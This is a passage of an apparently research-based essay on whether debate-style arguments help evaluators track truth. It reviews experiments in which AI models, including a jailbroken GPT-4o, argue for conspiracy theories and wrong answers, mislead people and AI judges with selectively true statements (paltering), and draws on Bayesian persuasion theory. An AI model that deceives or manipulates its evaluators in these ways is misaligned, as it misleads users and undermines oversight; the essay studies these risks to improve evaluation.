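Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by more than half and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. This happened about 15% of the time, compared with a failure rate under 1% when it had to argue against. In a sample of 60 such conversations, the model often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

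If 15% of the conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall average was a rise of 4.8, the other 85% must have raised it by about 8 points on average. Costello and colleagues report this as a 67% reduction from the standard model's effect and a 58% reduction from the jailbroken model's. But 8 points is roughly 67% and 58% of those models' effects, so the percentages probably describe how much of each effect remained.

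Whether to count refusals depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An arguer that declines to defend false claims gives her evidence by its choice of what to defend, as an honest expert does. If she wants to know about the arguments alone, she should leave the refused claims out on both sides, since the model may refuse only where the false case is hardest to make. Costello and colleagues compared conversations in which the model complied and argued for a theory with conversations against theories it would have agreed to defend. The truth advantage shrank to 3.2 points.

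The model still raised belief in conspiracy theories while mostly telling the truth. When it was instructed to be accurate, an AI fact-checker scored its claims from 0 to 100, and they averaged 90 in the case for a theory and 91 in the case against. This is *paltering*, misleading someone with statements that are each true. For example, an arguer who wants people to believe that aircraft are spraying chemicals can report that a laboratory found aluminium in air samples. That may well be true, so a line-by-line fact-check would find nothing to correct, but the aluminium could have come from dust, since it is common in soil.

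Paltering was common even without the instruction. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the jailbroken model still raised belief by 13.4 points and the standard model by 9.7. Economists have a theory of how far selectively presented true evidence can move even a perfectly rational listener, and these participants were not perfectly rational. Checking an arguer's individual statements therefore lowers β, the evaluator's chance of being convinced of something false, without bringing it near zero.

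She also can't count on the instruction. It worked because GPT-4o mostly followed it, and someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out.

### Questions with known answers

Conspiracy theories are an awkward test of truth because few people can say for certain that a given one is false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with one correct answer. People in a preliminary study got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

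Participants answered all the questions, said how confident they were, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually an AI model told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer.

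In the first experiment, the fifth conversation concerned a question on which the participant had little confidence. The adviser won people over 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second, it again did no better with the truth. A clear truth advantage appeared when the researchers combined the AI conversations from all four experiments, leaving out those in which the adviser's record could have influenced the result, and took account of how sure participants had been beforehand:

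| Participant's initial confidence | Persuaded when the AI was right | Persuaded when the AI was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 1.3 |

The percentages come from a statistical model fitted to 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant. Nearly all of the advantage came from confident, correct people, who became much harder to talk out of their answer. Confidence made little difference for people who were wrong.

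This makes sense if people resist a false argument by comparing it with what they already know. That is little help to an evaluator who wants advice because she lacks the knowledge. She also can't judge whether she has it by how sure she feels, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The advantage also seems to need an exchange of arguments. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line message naming an answer. In the early rounds without feedback, these messages persuaded participants 25% of the time when the answer was right and 32% when it was wrong, while conversations persuaded them 81% of the time when the answer was right and 48% when it was wrong. But each adviser in these rounds was either always right or always wrong, and in participants' first conversations the gap was much smaller, 65% against 59%. The result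 suggests, but does not establish, that conversation can expose weak arguments.

Participants could have protected themselves by noticing which advisers were unreliable. Whether they did depended on whether the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share of participants the AI persuaded in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
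|---|---|---|---|
| Final question of low confidence | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Final question of low confidence | No | 90% | 89% |
| Final question of high confidence | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Final question of high confidence | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times in a row, even though they had often rejected the first adviser's false claims in the earlier rounds. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Trust started high and fell with evidence of errors, and the researchers found little sign that it grew with a good record.

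Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 participants for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions, which included trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took the quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and they paid human persuaders for success.

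| Who argued | Correct answers when the persuader pushed the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader pushed the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both directions. It raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for falsehood, while the humans moved accuracy by 7.8 points either way. Measured in points, neither had a truth advantage. But 70% of people would have been right anyway, so fewer people could be won over to the truth than to falsehood. It is also reasonable to measure the share of each group that was won over. On balance, Claude won over 41% of those who would have been wrong and 22% of those who would have been right, which looks like a substantial truth advantage.

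Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders did not. When Claude argued for wrong answers, its success rate fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while there was no clear fall when it argued for right answers. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments were also less willing to follow it afterwards. These results are more hopeful than those of Jones and colleagues, whose participants kept trusting a bad adviser until someone told them the answers. The quiz with Claude was twice as long and paid for accuracy, and either difference could have made people more alert.

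Claude's chats averaged 70 words and the humans' 14, so length, along with other differences between the arguers, confounds the comparison of Claude with the humans. The researchers examined several features of style and found that one, the use of extreme words like "completely" and "totally", accounted for a small part of Claude's lead. Length does not affect the comparison of true with false answers in the same way, since each arguer defended both kinds.

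### Discriminability and criterion

An argument can make a judge better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it can make her readier to say yes to anything. Psychologists separate these two effects with *signal detection theory*, which began as a way to study how well people notice faint signals in noise.

In this theory, each answer gives the judge an impression of how right it is, and she accepts any answer whose impression exceeds some threshold. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions made by right and wrong answers overlap. Her *discriminability*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Her *criterion*, written c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative criterion means that she leans towards accepting.

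Both can be worked out from α and β, the rates at which she accepts right and wrong answers:

d′ = z(α) − z(β)

c = −½ [z(α) + z(β)]

Here z(x) converts a percentage into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and something then raises her acceptance of wrong answers to 36.6%.

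| Judge | α | β | d′ | c | Likelihood ratio when she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 4.0 |
| With a looser criterion | 91.0% | 36.6% | 1.68 | −0.50 | 2.5 |
| With lower discriminability | 63.4% | 36.6% | 0.68 | 0 | 1.7 |

The damage measured by β is the same in both cases, but only the judge with the looser criterion could undo it by being stricter. She can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before. If the judge with lower discriminability became stricter, she would reject even more of the right answers.

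These quantities help to settle the disagreement between scales in the quiz. If we treat choosing the persuader's answer as accepting it, people who took the quiz alone have a d′ of 1.06 and a criterion of 0. With Claude arguing, d′ is still 1.06 and the criterion is −0.40. With human persuaders, the figures are 1.09 and −0.23. Claude made people more willing to accept whatever answer it defended, but didn't change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. These figures come from group averages, which ignore differences between people. In a follow-up quiz that included questions about finance and conspiracies, with DeepSeek v3 as persuader, d′ fell from 1.37 to 1.17 by the same calculation, so a persuader can also make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

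Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied signal detection theory to AI judges. They asked 14 models to decide whether an answer to a question about an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, was correct. The judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation supporting it, written by another AI model. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

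A plain explanation raised the judges' average acceptance of wrong answers from 57.6% to 70.3%, and of right answers from 76.7% to 87.4%. The criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 on average, while discriminability barely changed. As a result, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance fell from 1.33 to 1.24. But a rejection became better evidence that an answer was wrong, because judges rejected wrong answers 2.4 times as often as right ones, up from 1.8 times without explanations.

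Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points, because accepting more right answers offset most of the errors from accepting more wrong ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss that the judges were accepting more answers of both kinds, and could then overestimate any model these judges scored.

The arguing model was also instructed to use 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and dense information. On average, these lowered judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 for a plain justification. The text's effectiveness was unrelated to how rhetorical it was and depended on whether the explanation supported the particular answer. Empty text structured like an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation for another question made them much stricter. These results are a reason for evaluators not to rely on spotting manipulative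 language.

Knowing the answer only partly helped the judges. On easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when no argument was given and 77% when a persuasive one was. Instructing the judges to decide conservatively increased rejection of wrong answers by a quarter on average, as we would expect if the problem lies mainly in the criterion. The effect varied greatly between models, and the instruction did not help one of them.

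Gemini 3.1 Pro responded little to the content of explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though explanations did mislead it on a separate set of images. The average over 14 judges is therefore a poor guide to any one of them, and anyone who plans to use a particular model as a judge should test that model.

### Swapping sides when nobody knows the answer

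Measuring discriminability requires questions with known answers, but Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI judges on legal questions that have none. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models of differing skill acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side of every case, 1,200 in all. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts of a case and two opposing arguments by different advocates, in random order, and was asked who should win. They ran 20 judge configurations, some of which were the same model with more or less time to reason.

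Since each advocate appears on either side at random, a judge who decided on the merits alone would let each of them win about half the time. Any departure from half must come from the advocates. For a pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis define *pairwise persuadability* as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for each and n is the number of trials between them. It runs from 0 to 0.5. If one advocate wins 75 trials in 100 and the other 25, p₂ is 0.25. The *population persuadability* of a judge averages this over all the pairs of advocates, weighted by the number of trials.

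Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. In the most unevenly matched pair, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge, and at the upper end the choice of advocate would nearly decide the case.

Some of this may be legitimate, because a better advocate may find a better legal argument, and a good judge should respond to that. The researchers also had the advocates write with a summary of the real lawyers' arguments from the case. If the weaker advocates were losing because they lacked good arguments, the summary should have helped them catch up. For the large commercial judge models, the summary changed population persuadability by no more than 0.015. This suggests presentation matters, although the stronger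 advocates may have made better use of the same summary.

Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that a score near zero has two possible explanations. The judge may have reached an independent view and stuck to it, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one and so decide at random or by something irrelevant, like which argument came first. A judge that always sided with the first argument would score about zero, because each advocate goes first in about half of the trials. The researchers therefore ran further trials in which they changed the order of the arguments or gave the judge only one side. They found evidence that, for at least some models, the low scores reflect a failure to distinguish good arguments from bad.

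On questions with known answers, d′ would be high for a judge who tracks the truth and about zero for one who doesn't, so the two would be easy to separate. Without known answers, swapping sides can measure how much the advocate's identity affects the verdict, but not how much the truth does.

### How hard the arguer tries on the false side

In all these experiments, β depends on how good a case someone made for the wrong answer. A lazy or reluctant arguer makes a method look more truth-tracking than it is. Examples are GPT-4o's refusals and the concessions in the study by Jones and colleagues. AI advisers in that study gave up their position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in only one of 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one.

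Nearly half of these concessions came from a single question. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the adviser had to argue that it reaches half its tenth-day size on day 5, although the correct answer is day 9. The adviser conceded 54% of the time. In the experiment that used a newer model, GPT-5, and left out this question and others like it, the AI never conceded in 702 conversations.

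Leaving out the few conversations in which the AI conceded reduced its overall truth advantage in the combined analysis to just below statistical significance, though the link with participants' confidence remained. It is not obvious that these conversations should be left out. If the AI conceded because a participant understood the question too well for it to have any answer left, the concession reflects a real advantage for the truth. But if the AI was just bad at following instructions, a more determined arguer would have had a better chance of defending the false answer.

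Human arguers show the same problem more clearly. In one experiment, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one, a bigger gap than GPT-5's 78% and 63%. But the advisers had first answered the questions themselves. When they argued against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. They did worst when defending a false answer they had rejected, so much of the truth advantage seems to come from people being poor liars. An evaluator shouldn't expect the same advantage when the arguer believes the false claim or is a practised liar.

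An AI model's leanings could matter in a similar way. Jones and colleagues point out that their models would have given the true answer if asked directly, so the truth advantage may be an advantage for whichever answer a model already leans towards. A model that had learned a falsehood, or whose developer had trained it to favour one, might argue better for it than for the truth.

The measured β is therefore best read as a lower limit on what a more determined arguer could achieve with the same evaluators. A high β is more informative than a low one because it shows that someone can make false claims convincing.

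Experiments also often use a proxy for falsehood. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a proxy for claims with little support, but note that not all conspiracy theories are false. If a few of the participants' theories were true, some of the shift in belief that looks like deception was movement towards the truth. Trivia and physics questions avoid this problem because they have settled answers, but an overseer needs help most with questions that nobody has settled.

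Averages over many questions can also hide large differences between topics. The jailbroken GPT-4o raised belief in theories that the September 11 attacks were an inside job by 19 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 26 when it argued against them. For COVID-19 theories, belief rose by 21 points and fell by 18. For theories of election manipulation in the United States, it rose by 14 and fell by 6, and the 6-point fall could be due to chance. These groups had between 43 and 101 participants, too few to be sure that the topics really differ. If they do, the average difference of roughly zero between the two effects describes none of them well, and a method that is reliable for one topic could mislead on another.

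## How far truthful signals can move a belief

GPT-4o's mostly accurate arguments for conspiracy theories may have worked only because its listeners reasoned badly. But an arguer can also change the beliefs of someone who reasons perfectly, knows the arguer's goal and hears nothing false. *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory from economics, gives the most an arguer can achieve this way, which makes it a benchmark for the both-sides test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the theory with an example about a prosecutor and a judge.

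### The prosecutor's investigation

The prosecutor and the judge agree that there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law makes him report the full outcome of his investigation, so he cannot lie or hide anything. But he chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what he chose and why.

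If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs an investigation that settles the question, she convicts 30% of the time. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge, so she convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, who are all innocent.

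She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. Nobody has fooled her, since the chance of guilt among the defendants she convicts really is 50%. But the investigation has not made her verdicts more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about 70 defendants in 100. With the investigation, she is right about the 30 guilty ones and 40 of the innocent ones, which is also 70.

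The prosecutor makes her only as sure of guilt as she needs to be to convict. If she were 60% sure when she convicted, he could have chosen a slightly less accurate test that implicated more innocent people, and she would still have convicted everyone it implicated. When she acquits, she is certain of innocence, because a test that cleared any guilty people would lose him convictions he could have won.

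### Two limits

The judge ends up at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in 40, so her average belief is still 30%. This is true of any investigation. If P(s) is the chance of seeing result s, then her average belief afterwards is

Σ P(s) × P(guilty | s) = Σ P(guilty and s) = P(guilty),

which is where she started. An investigation that might raise her belief must therefore also have some chance of lowering it. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved the converse too. For any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior, some investigation produces it, provided that the prosecutor can run whatever test he likes.

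The other limit follows from this. Let q be the chance that her belief ends up at some level t or higher. Those cases contribute at least q × t to the average, and the remaining cases can't contribute less than zero, so q × t is at most the prior. Hence

q ≤ prior / t.

If a judge starts with a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty, a truthful signal has at most a 0.3/0.9, or one in three, chance of raising her belief to 0.9 or above. A prosecutor reaches this limit with a test that, for every 100 defendants, implicates all 30 guilty ones and an average of about 3.3 of the 70 innocent ones.

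| Belief the judge requires | Defendants she convicts | Innocent defendants she convicts | Likelihood ratio | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 42.9% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 70% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 5.4 | 87.1% |
| 90% | 33.3% | 4.8% | 21 | 96.7% |
| 99% | 30.3% | 0.4% | 231 | 99.7% |

A stricter judge gets better evidence because the prosecutor has to supply it to win, but only if the judge applies the standard she announces. If she announces a 90% standard and then convicts at 60% because guilt is more likely than not, the prosecutor will soon investigate only enough to meet the lower standard. The table also assumes that a precise test exists. Where forensic science can't provide one, a strict judge will mostly acquit.

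Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best investigation with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the judge's belief in guilt, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff, which is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph would climb in a straight line from 0 (at belief 0) to 1 (at belief 0.5), then lie flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, the best conviction rate the prosecutor can get. The ends of the sloped section, at beliefs 0 and 0.5, are the two beliefs he should aim to produce. The method works because the point on the line above the prior is a mixture of the outcomes at the two ends, weighted so that the average belief equals the prior.

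Mathematicians call the string the *concave envelope* of the graph. The prosecutor gains nothing from revealing information if the string touches the graph at the prior. This is the case when the judge already believes that guilt is at least 50% likely, so the prosecutor should then reveal nothing. An arguer whose payoff rises ever more slowly with the evaluator's belief should also reveal nothing, and one whose payoff rises ever faster should reveal everything.

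### When an honest method fails the both-sides test

Sensitivity requires that the judge would not have been convinced had the defendant been innocent. The prosecutor's investigation convinces her in 43% of cases where the defendant is innocent, so it would fail a test that limited β to, say, 10%. It would fail even though the prosecutor reported everything he found and the judge reasoned correctly from it. A method that fails the test may therefore be truthful but designed to be no more informative than its designer needed.

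The failure still matters because the evidence is weak whether or not anyone lied. Whenever a method convinces a Bayesian evaluator who understands it, its likelihood ratio must be at least the odds she requires divided by the odds she started with. For a judge who starts at 30% and requires 50%, the minimum is 1 ÷ (3/7), or about 2.3. If she requires 90%, it is 9 ÷ (3/7), or 21. When an experiment finds a lower ratio, the evaluators were convinced more easily than their own standard justified.

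### When beliefs move further than the limits allow

The limits hold if the evaluator updates by Bayes' rule, knows how the arguer produced his evidence, and has a prior that is right for the kind of case she is judging. If an arguer exceeds them, at least one of these conditions was not met.

The judge may not be Bayesian. If she treats "the test points to guilt" as proof, forgetting that the test also implicates three in seven innocent people, she will be certain of guilt in 60 cases out of 100. Her average belief in guilt will be 60%, double the prior of 30%.

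The judge may also be wrong about what the arguer did. Suppose the prosecutor promises to run his test once but secretly repeats it, up to three times, until it points to guilt. If the repeats are independent, the test now implicates an innocent defendant 81% of the time, since 1 − (4/7)³ ≈ 0.81. The judge convicts 87 defendants in 100, believing each is 50% likely to be guilty, when the true probability is 34.5%. Her average belief in guilt across all defendants is 43%. If she had known about the repeats, she would have acquitted them all.

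So breaking a commitment helps the prosecutor only if the judge doesn't realise it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender (their word for the arguer) never gains more in any other communication game than he could by committing to an investigation in advance, so long as the receiver understands the game. A lack of commitment therefore cannot push a Bayesian past the limits unless she has a false belief about the sender's method.

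In the remaining case, her prior is wrong and the shift may be entirely legitimate. Suppose the judge starts each case 30% confident of guilt, but 60% of the defendants in her court are guilty. If she saw conclusive evidence in every case, she would become certain of guilt in 60% of them, and her average belief would double. Each update would be correct, and the average would rise because her prior was too low. Keeping it at 30% would require hiding the evidence from her.

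An average shift in belief is therefore not in itself a sign of manipulation. Experimenters have to check whether the average moved toward the actual share of claims that are true. If most conspiracy theories are false, good arguments should lower the average belief of people who start near 50%. A rise, like the 4.8 points that the accuracy-bound GPT-4o produced, is much harder to justify this way.

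People who disagree about the prior also disagree about what honest evidence will do. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* describes a politician who can run a trial of a policy before a bureaucrat decides how hard to work on it. In the example, the bureaucrat's effort rises more and more slowly as he becomes more optimistic. If the two share a prior, no trial would raise his average effort. But if the politician is more optimistic, she expects an informative trial to move him towards her view, so she may want to run one. She could sincerely expect this and still be wrong, because her expectation depends on her own prior.

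### Disclosure without commitment

Often nobody can commit to an investigation in advance, and the arguer chooses which of his existing evidence to show. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each modelled this situation in 1981, assuming that the arguer must tell the truth but may withhold some of it. In these models, a sceptical receiver can learn everything the arguer knows.

Imagine sellers whose products have laboratory scores from 1 to 5, all equally common. A seller can show the certificate stating his score or withhold it, but he can't forge it. If every seller withheld it, buyers would assume a score of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show their certificates. Buyers would then know that a seller who shows nothing has a 1, 2 or 3, and assume 2. Sellers with a 3 would then show their certificates too, which would lower the assumption to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would follow. In the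 end only sellers with a 1 have a reason to show nothing, so buyers know every product's score.

This unravelling depends on buyers knowing that there is a certificate to hide. If half of the sellers never had their product tested, buyers can't assume that a silent seller is hiding a bad result. Untested products average 3. If sellers with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the products of silent sellers average about 2.6, so a seller with a 3 still shows his certificate, but those with a 1 or a 2 are better off saying nothing. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a decision maker may not need competition between interested parties to learn everything, if he is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and about what those parties want.

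Someone chatting with an AI model about a conspiracy theory usually doesn't know which facts exist, so she can't notice which ones are missing.

The judge knows that the prosecutor has reported everything he found, but she still learns less than the buyers do, because he decides how much to find out and deliberately stays ignorant. The sellers already know their scores, so they can only withhold them. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of tobacco companies, which commission outside studies of smoking and can limit how precise those studies are.

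They also show that the prosecutor would gain nothing from the right to conceal his findings, as long as he cannot falsify them and the judge knows which investigation he ran. The possible outcomes are the same as when he must report everything. Kamenica (2019) thinks this equivalence may not matter much in practice, because in most applications the assumption of full commitment is closer to how the real institution works. It does imply that an evaluator needs to know what the arguer went looking for, so that she can draw her own conclusions from his silence. Major biomedical journals apply the same idea when they refuse to consider a randomised trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

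### Competing senders

The prosecutor has left the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt for each of 60 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty. If a defence lawyer can also commission any test, and must also report the result, he needs only one that conclusively identifies a guilty defendant. The other 59 are then 29 guilty and 30 innocent people, so the chance of guilt falls to 49% and the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor can answer with a test that clears one innocent defendant. That leaves 29 guilty and 29 innocent, and the judge convicts all 58.

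As long as the judge is unsure about anyone, one side dislikes her verdict and can change it by adding a little information, so the contest stops only when she knows who is guilty. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) studies a general version, in which several senders publicly choose what to investigate and then disclose verifiable results. In that model, more competition tends to increase the information revealed. The senders start without private information, and each can choose any test, including one that builds on the others' tests, as the defence's did here.

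Competition has a weaker effect in other settings. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender reveals information about the quality of his own proposal, hoping the receiver will choose it. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but they reveal everything only as the number of senders approaches infinity. A laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), found that two senders together revealed more than one did. The first sender used the noisy signal less than a lone sender, and receivers earned more. The two senders still did not reveal everything, although the theory predicted they would.

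Milgrom and Roberts are less hopeful about decision makers who are unsophisticated or not well informed, for whom competition is not generally enough. A weak judge listening to two strong AI systems is in this position, and the outcome depends on whether she can follow the rebuttal.

### Supplying the interpretation

So far the judge has known how to read the evidence. She knew that the test implicates three in seven innocent people, and the prosecutor couldn't tell her otherwise. But real arguers spend much of their time explaining what evidence means. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a theory of this. Everyone can see the data, and the persuader offers a *model*, which states how likely the data would be if a claim were true and if it were false. The receiver compares his model with the one she already has, adopts whichever makes the data more probable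 given her prior, and then updates by Bayes' rule.

In their example, an investor named Pat believes that 20 in 100 actively managed funds are good, and he will invest in one if he is at least 50% sure that it is good. He thinks that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year, which is 15 good funds and 20 bad ones out of every 100 funds. A fund with high returns therefore has a 15 in 35 chance of being good, or 43%, so Pat doesn't invest.

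If a broker tells Pat that only good funds have high returns, Pat rejects the story because it explains the data worse than his own view does. At most 20 funds in 100 would have high returns under the broker's story, compared with 35 under Pat's view. The broker can persuade him by saying instead that all 20 good funds have high returns and so do 15 of the 80 bad ones. This also gives 35 funds, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people accept a persuader's story when it explains the data as well as their own view does. Pat now thinks the chance that the fund is good is 20 in 35, or 57%, and invests.

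The broker can raise Pat's belief that the fund is good no higher than Pat's prior divided by the probability that Pat's own model gives to the data, which here is 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. If Pat had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the limit would have been 33% and no story would have persuaded him to buy the fund. A story that moves beliefs a lot has to give the data a low probability, which counts against the story. Persuaders can therefore move beliefs furthest when the receiver's own model explains the data poorly, as it does for noisy data like financial returns.

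This limit applies to each set of data separately, so the broker can get around the rule about averages. If the fund had *low* returns, the chance that it is good would be 5 in 65, or 8%, under Pat's own view. The broker could then say that good funds always have a poor year at this stage, and that 45 of the 80 bad ones do too. That story also gives exactly 65 funds with low returns, so Pat adopts it and raises the chance to 20 in 65, or 31%.

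| Last year's returns | How often, on Pat's own view | Belief on Pat's own view | Belief after the broker's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35% | 43% | 57% |
| Low | 65% | 8% | 31% |
| Average belief | | 20% | 40% |

Pat's belief rises from 20% whatever happens, and on average it doubles. Nobody forged any data, and Pat applied Bayes' rule correctly to each story. His mistake was to let the broker choose the story after seeing the returns.

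Even an evaluator who starts with the true model can lose out in this way. An investor is judging an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The true model is that his chance of success is the same each time. If she had no idea beforehand what that chance was, she estimates that his next company has a 57% chance of success. A persuader says that something changed and only the last three companies count, which raises her estimate to 80%. The exact record has a probability of 1.7% under the true model and 8.3% under the false one, so she picks the false one, which fits better. If she will consider any interpretation, a persuader can raise her estimate to 99%.

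Schwartzstein and Sunderam examined Jim Collins's business book *Good to Great* (2001), which picked out 11 companies that had begun to beat the stock market and explained what they had in common. In Collins's data, the theory that the companies' prospects had changed was eight times as likely as the theory that they were just lucky. With nearly 20 more years of returns, during which the companies did slightly worse than average, it was 25% less likely than the luck theory.

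*Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) shows that making the persuader speak before the data arrive doesn't solve this if he can tell more than one story. Before an election, a politician can say both that the voting system is fair and that his enemies are rigging it. Supporters who expect him to win will adopt the first story if he wins and the second if he loses, and will believe he is the rightful winner either way.

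The prosecutor could do the same by offering the judge two stories before anyone looks for fingerprints. In the first, guilty people always leave prints, and so do three in seven innocent people. In the second, guilty people always wipe their prints away, and three in seven innocent people leave none. If the police find prints, which had a 60% probability under the first story and 40% under the second, the judge adopts the first story and becomes 50% sure of guilt. If they find no prints, the second story fits better by the same margin, and she is again 50% sure. She convicts every time, compared with 60% of the time when the prosecutor could only choose which truthful evidence to produce.

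Aina works out exactly which beliefs a persuader can produce. Suppose he wants the judge to hold a particular belief after each possible observation. For each one, some story leading to that belief fits the observation best, and he can produce the whole set of beliefs if these best fits add up to at least 1. With two possible observations and a prior of 30%, he could get the judge to 60% whatever the police found. With a prior of 50%, he could get her to believe anything. More possible observations also help him, and with four, a judge who started at 30% could end up certain of guilt in every case. An evaluator who already has her own explanation is harder to move, since the stories must also beat hers.

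The judge could protect herself if she knew how often the police find prints. The first story implies that they do in 60% of cases and the second in 40%, so if the real figure is 50%, both stories are wrong. Ispano (2022), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, analyses a receiver who accepts only models that don't distort the overall frequency of the news. A persuader can still profit if he can offer a different model for each piece of news. The broker's two stories pass this check because both imply that 35% of funds have high returns. They are inconsistent only with each other, since every good fund has high returns in one story and none does in the other.

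This suggests that when an arguer interprets evidence for the evaluator, she should ask what he would have said if the evidence had come out the other way. If he would have drawn the same conclusion, he is like the man at the zoo who rules out a disguised mule whatever he sees, and his explanation, however good, gives her no reason to believe the conclusion. She will do better still if he gives her a single interpretation before either of them sees the data.

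Competition helps when arguers supply facts, but it may not help when they supply interpretations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who have the same evidence and offer the jury rival explanations of it. Each can beat the other with an explanation that fits the evidence better. The best-fitting explanation is that the evidence was bound to turn up whether or not the defendant was guilty, so the jury learns nothing about guilt from it. If the jurors will consider any interpretation, they reach the verdict they would have reached without the evidence, and collecting more of it makes no difference. Evidence still affects the verdict if some facts have only one possible reading. The result may also change if the prosecutor speaks first and the jurors have time to absorb her account, because the defence may then be unable to change their minds.

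Two equally skilled arguers can move a judge's belief towards the truth when they present new facts she can verify, but can leave it unchanged when they can only offer new interpretations of facts she already has.

Experiments give some support to these theories' assumption that people choose the best-fitting story. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries) found that narratives persuade people more when they fit the facts, that senders adapt their narratives to the facts, and that it is difficult to protect people against this. The effects of false stories also seem harder to undo than those of false numbers. In the online experiments in *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), false numbers had little or no effect on beliefs, but false stories had a substantial effect that outlasted correction.

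### Language models as senders and receivers

The prosecutor had a short list of possible signals, but a language model can write anything. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that the classic solutions fail when the sender can use all of natural language, and uses language models to search for good strategies. The limits also describe what a sender could achieve if designing evidence and stories took no effort. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computing a brain or machine needs to produce a persuasive message as a major influence on when and how people persuade each other. If AI makes such messages easier to produce, we should expect arguers to get closer to the limits.

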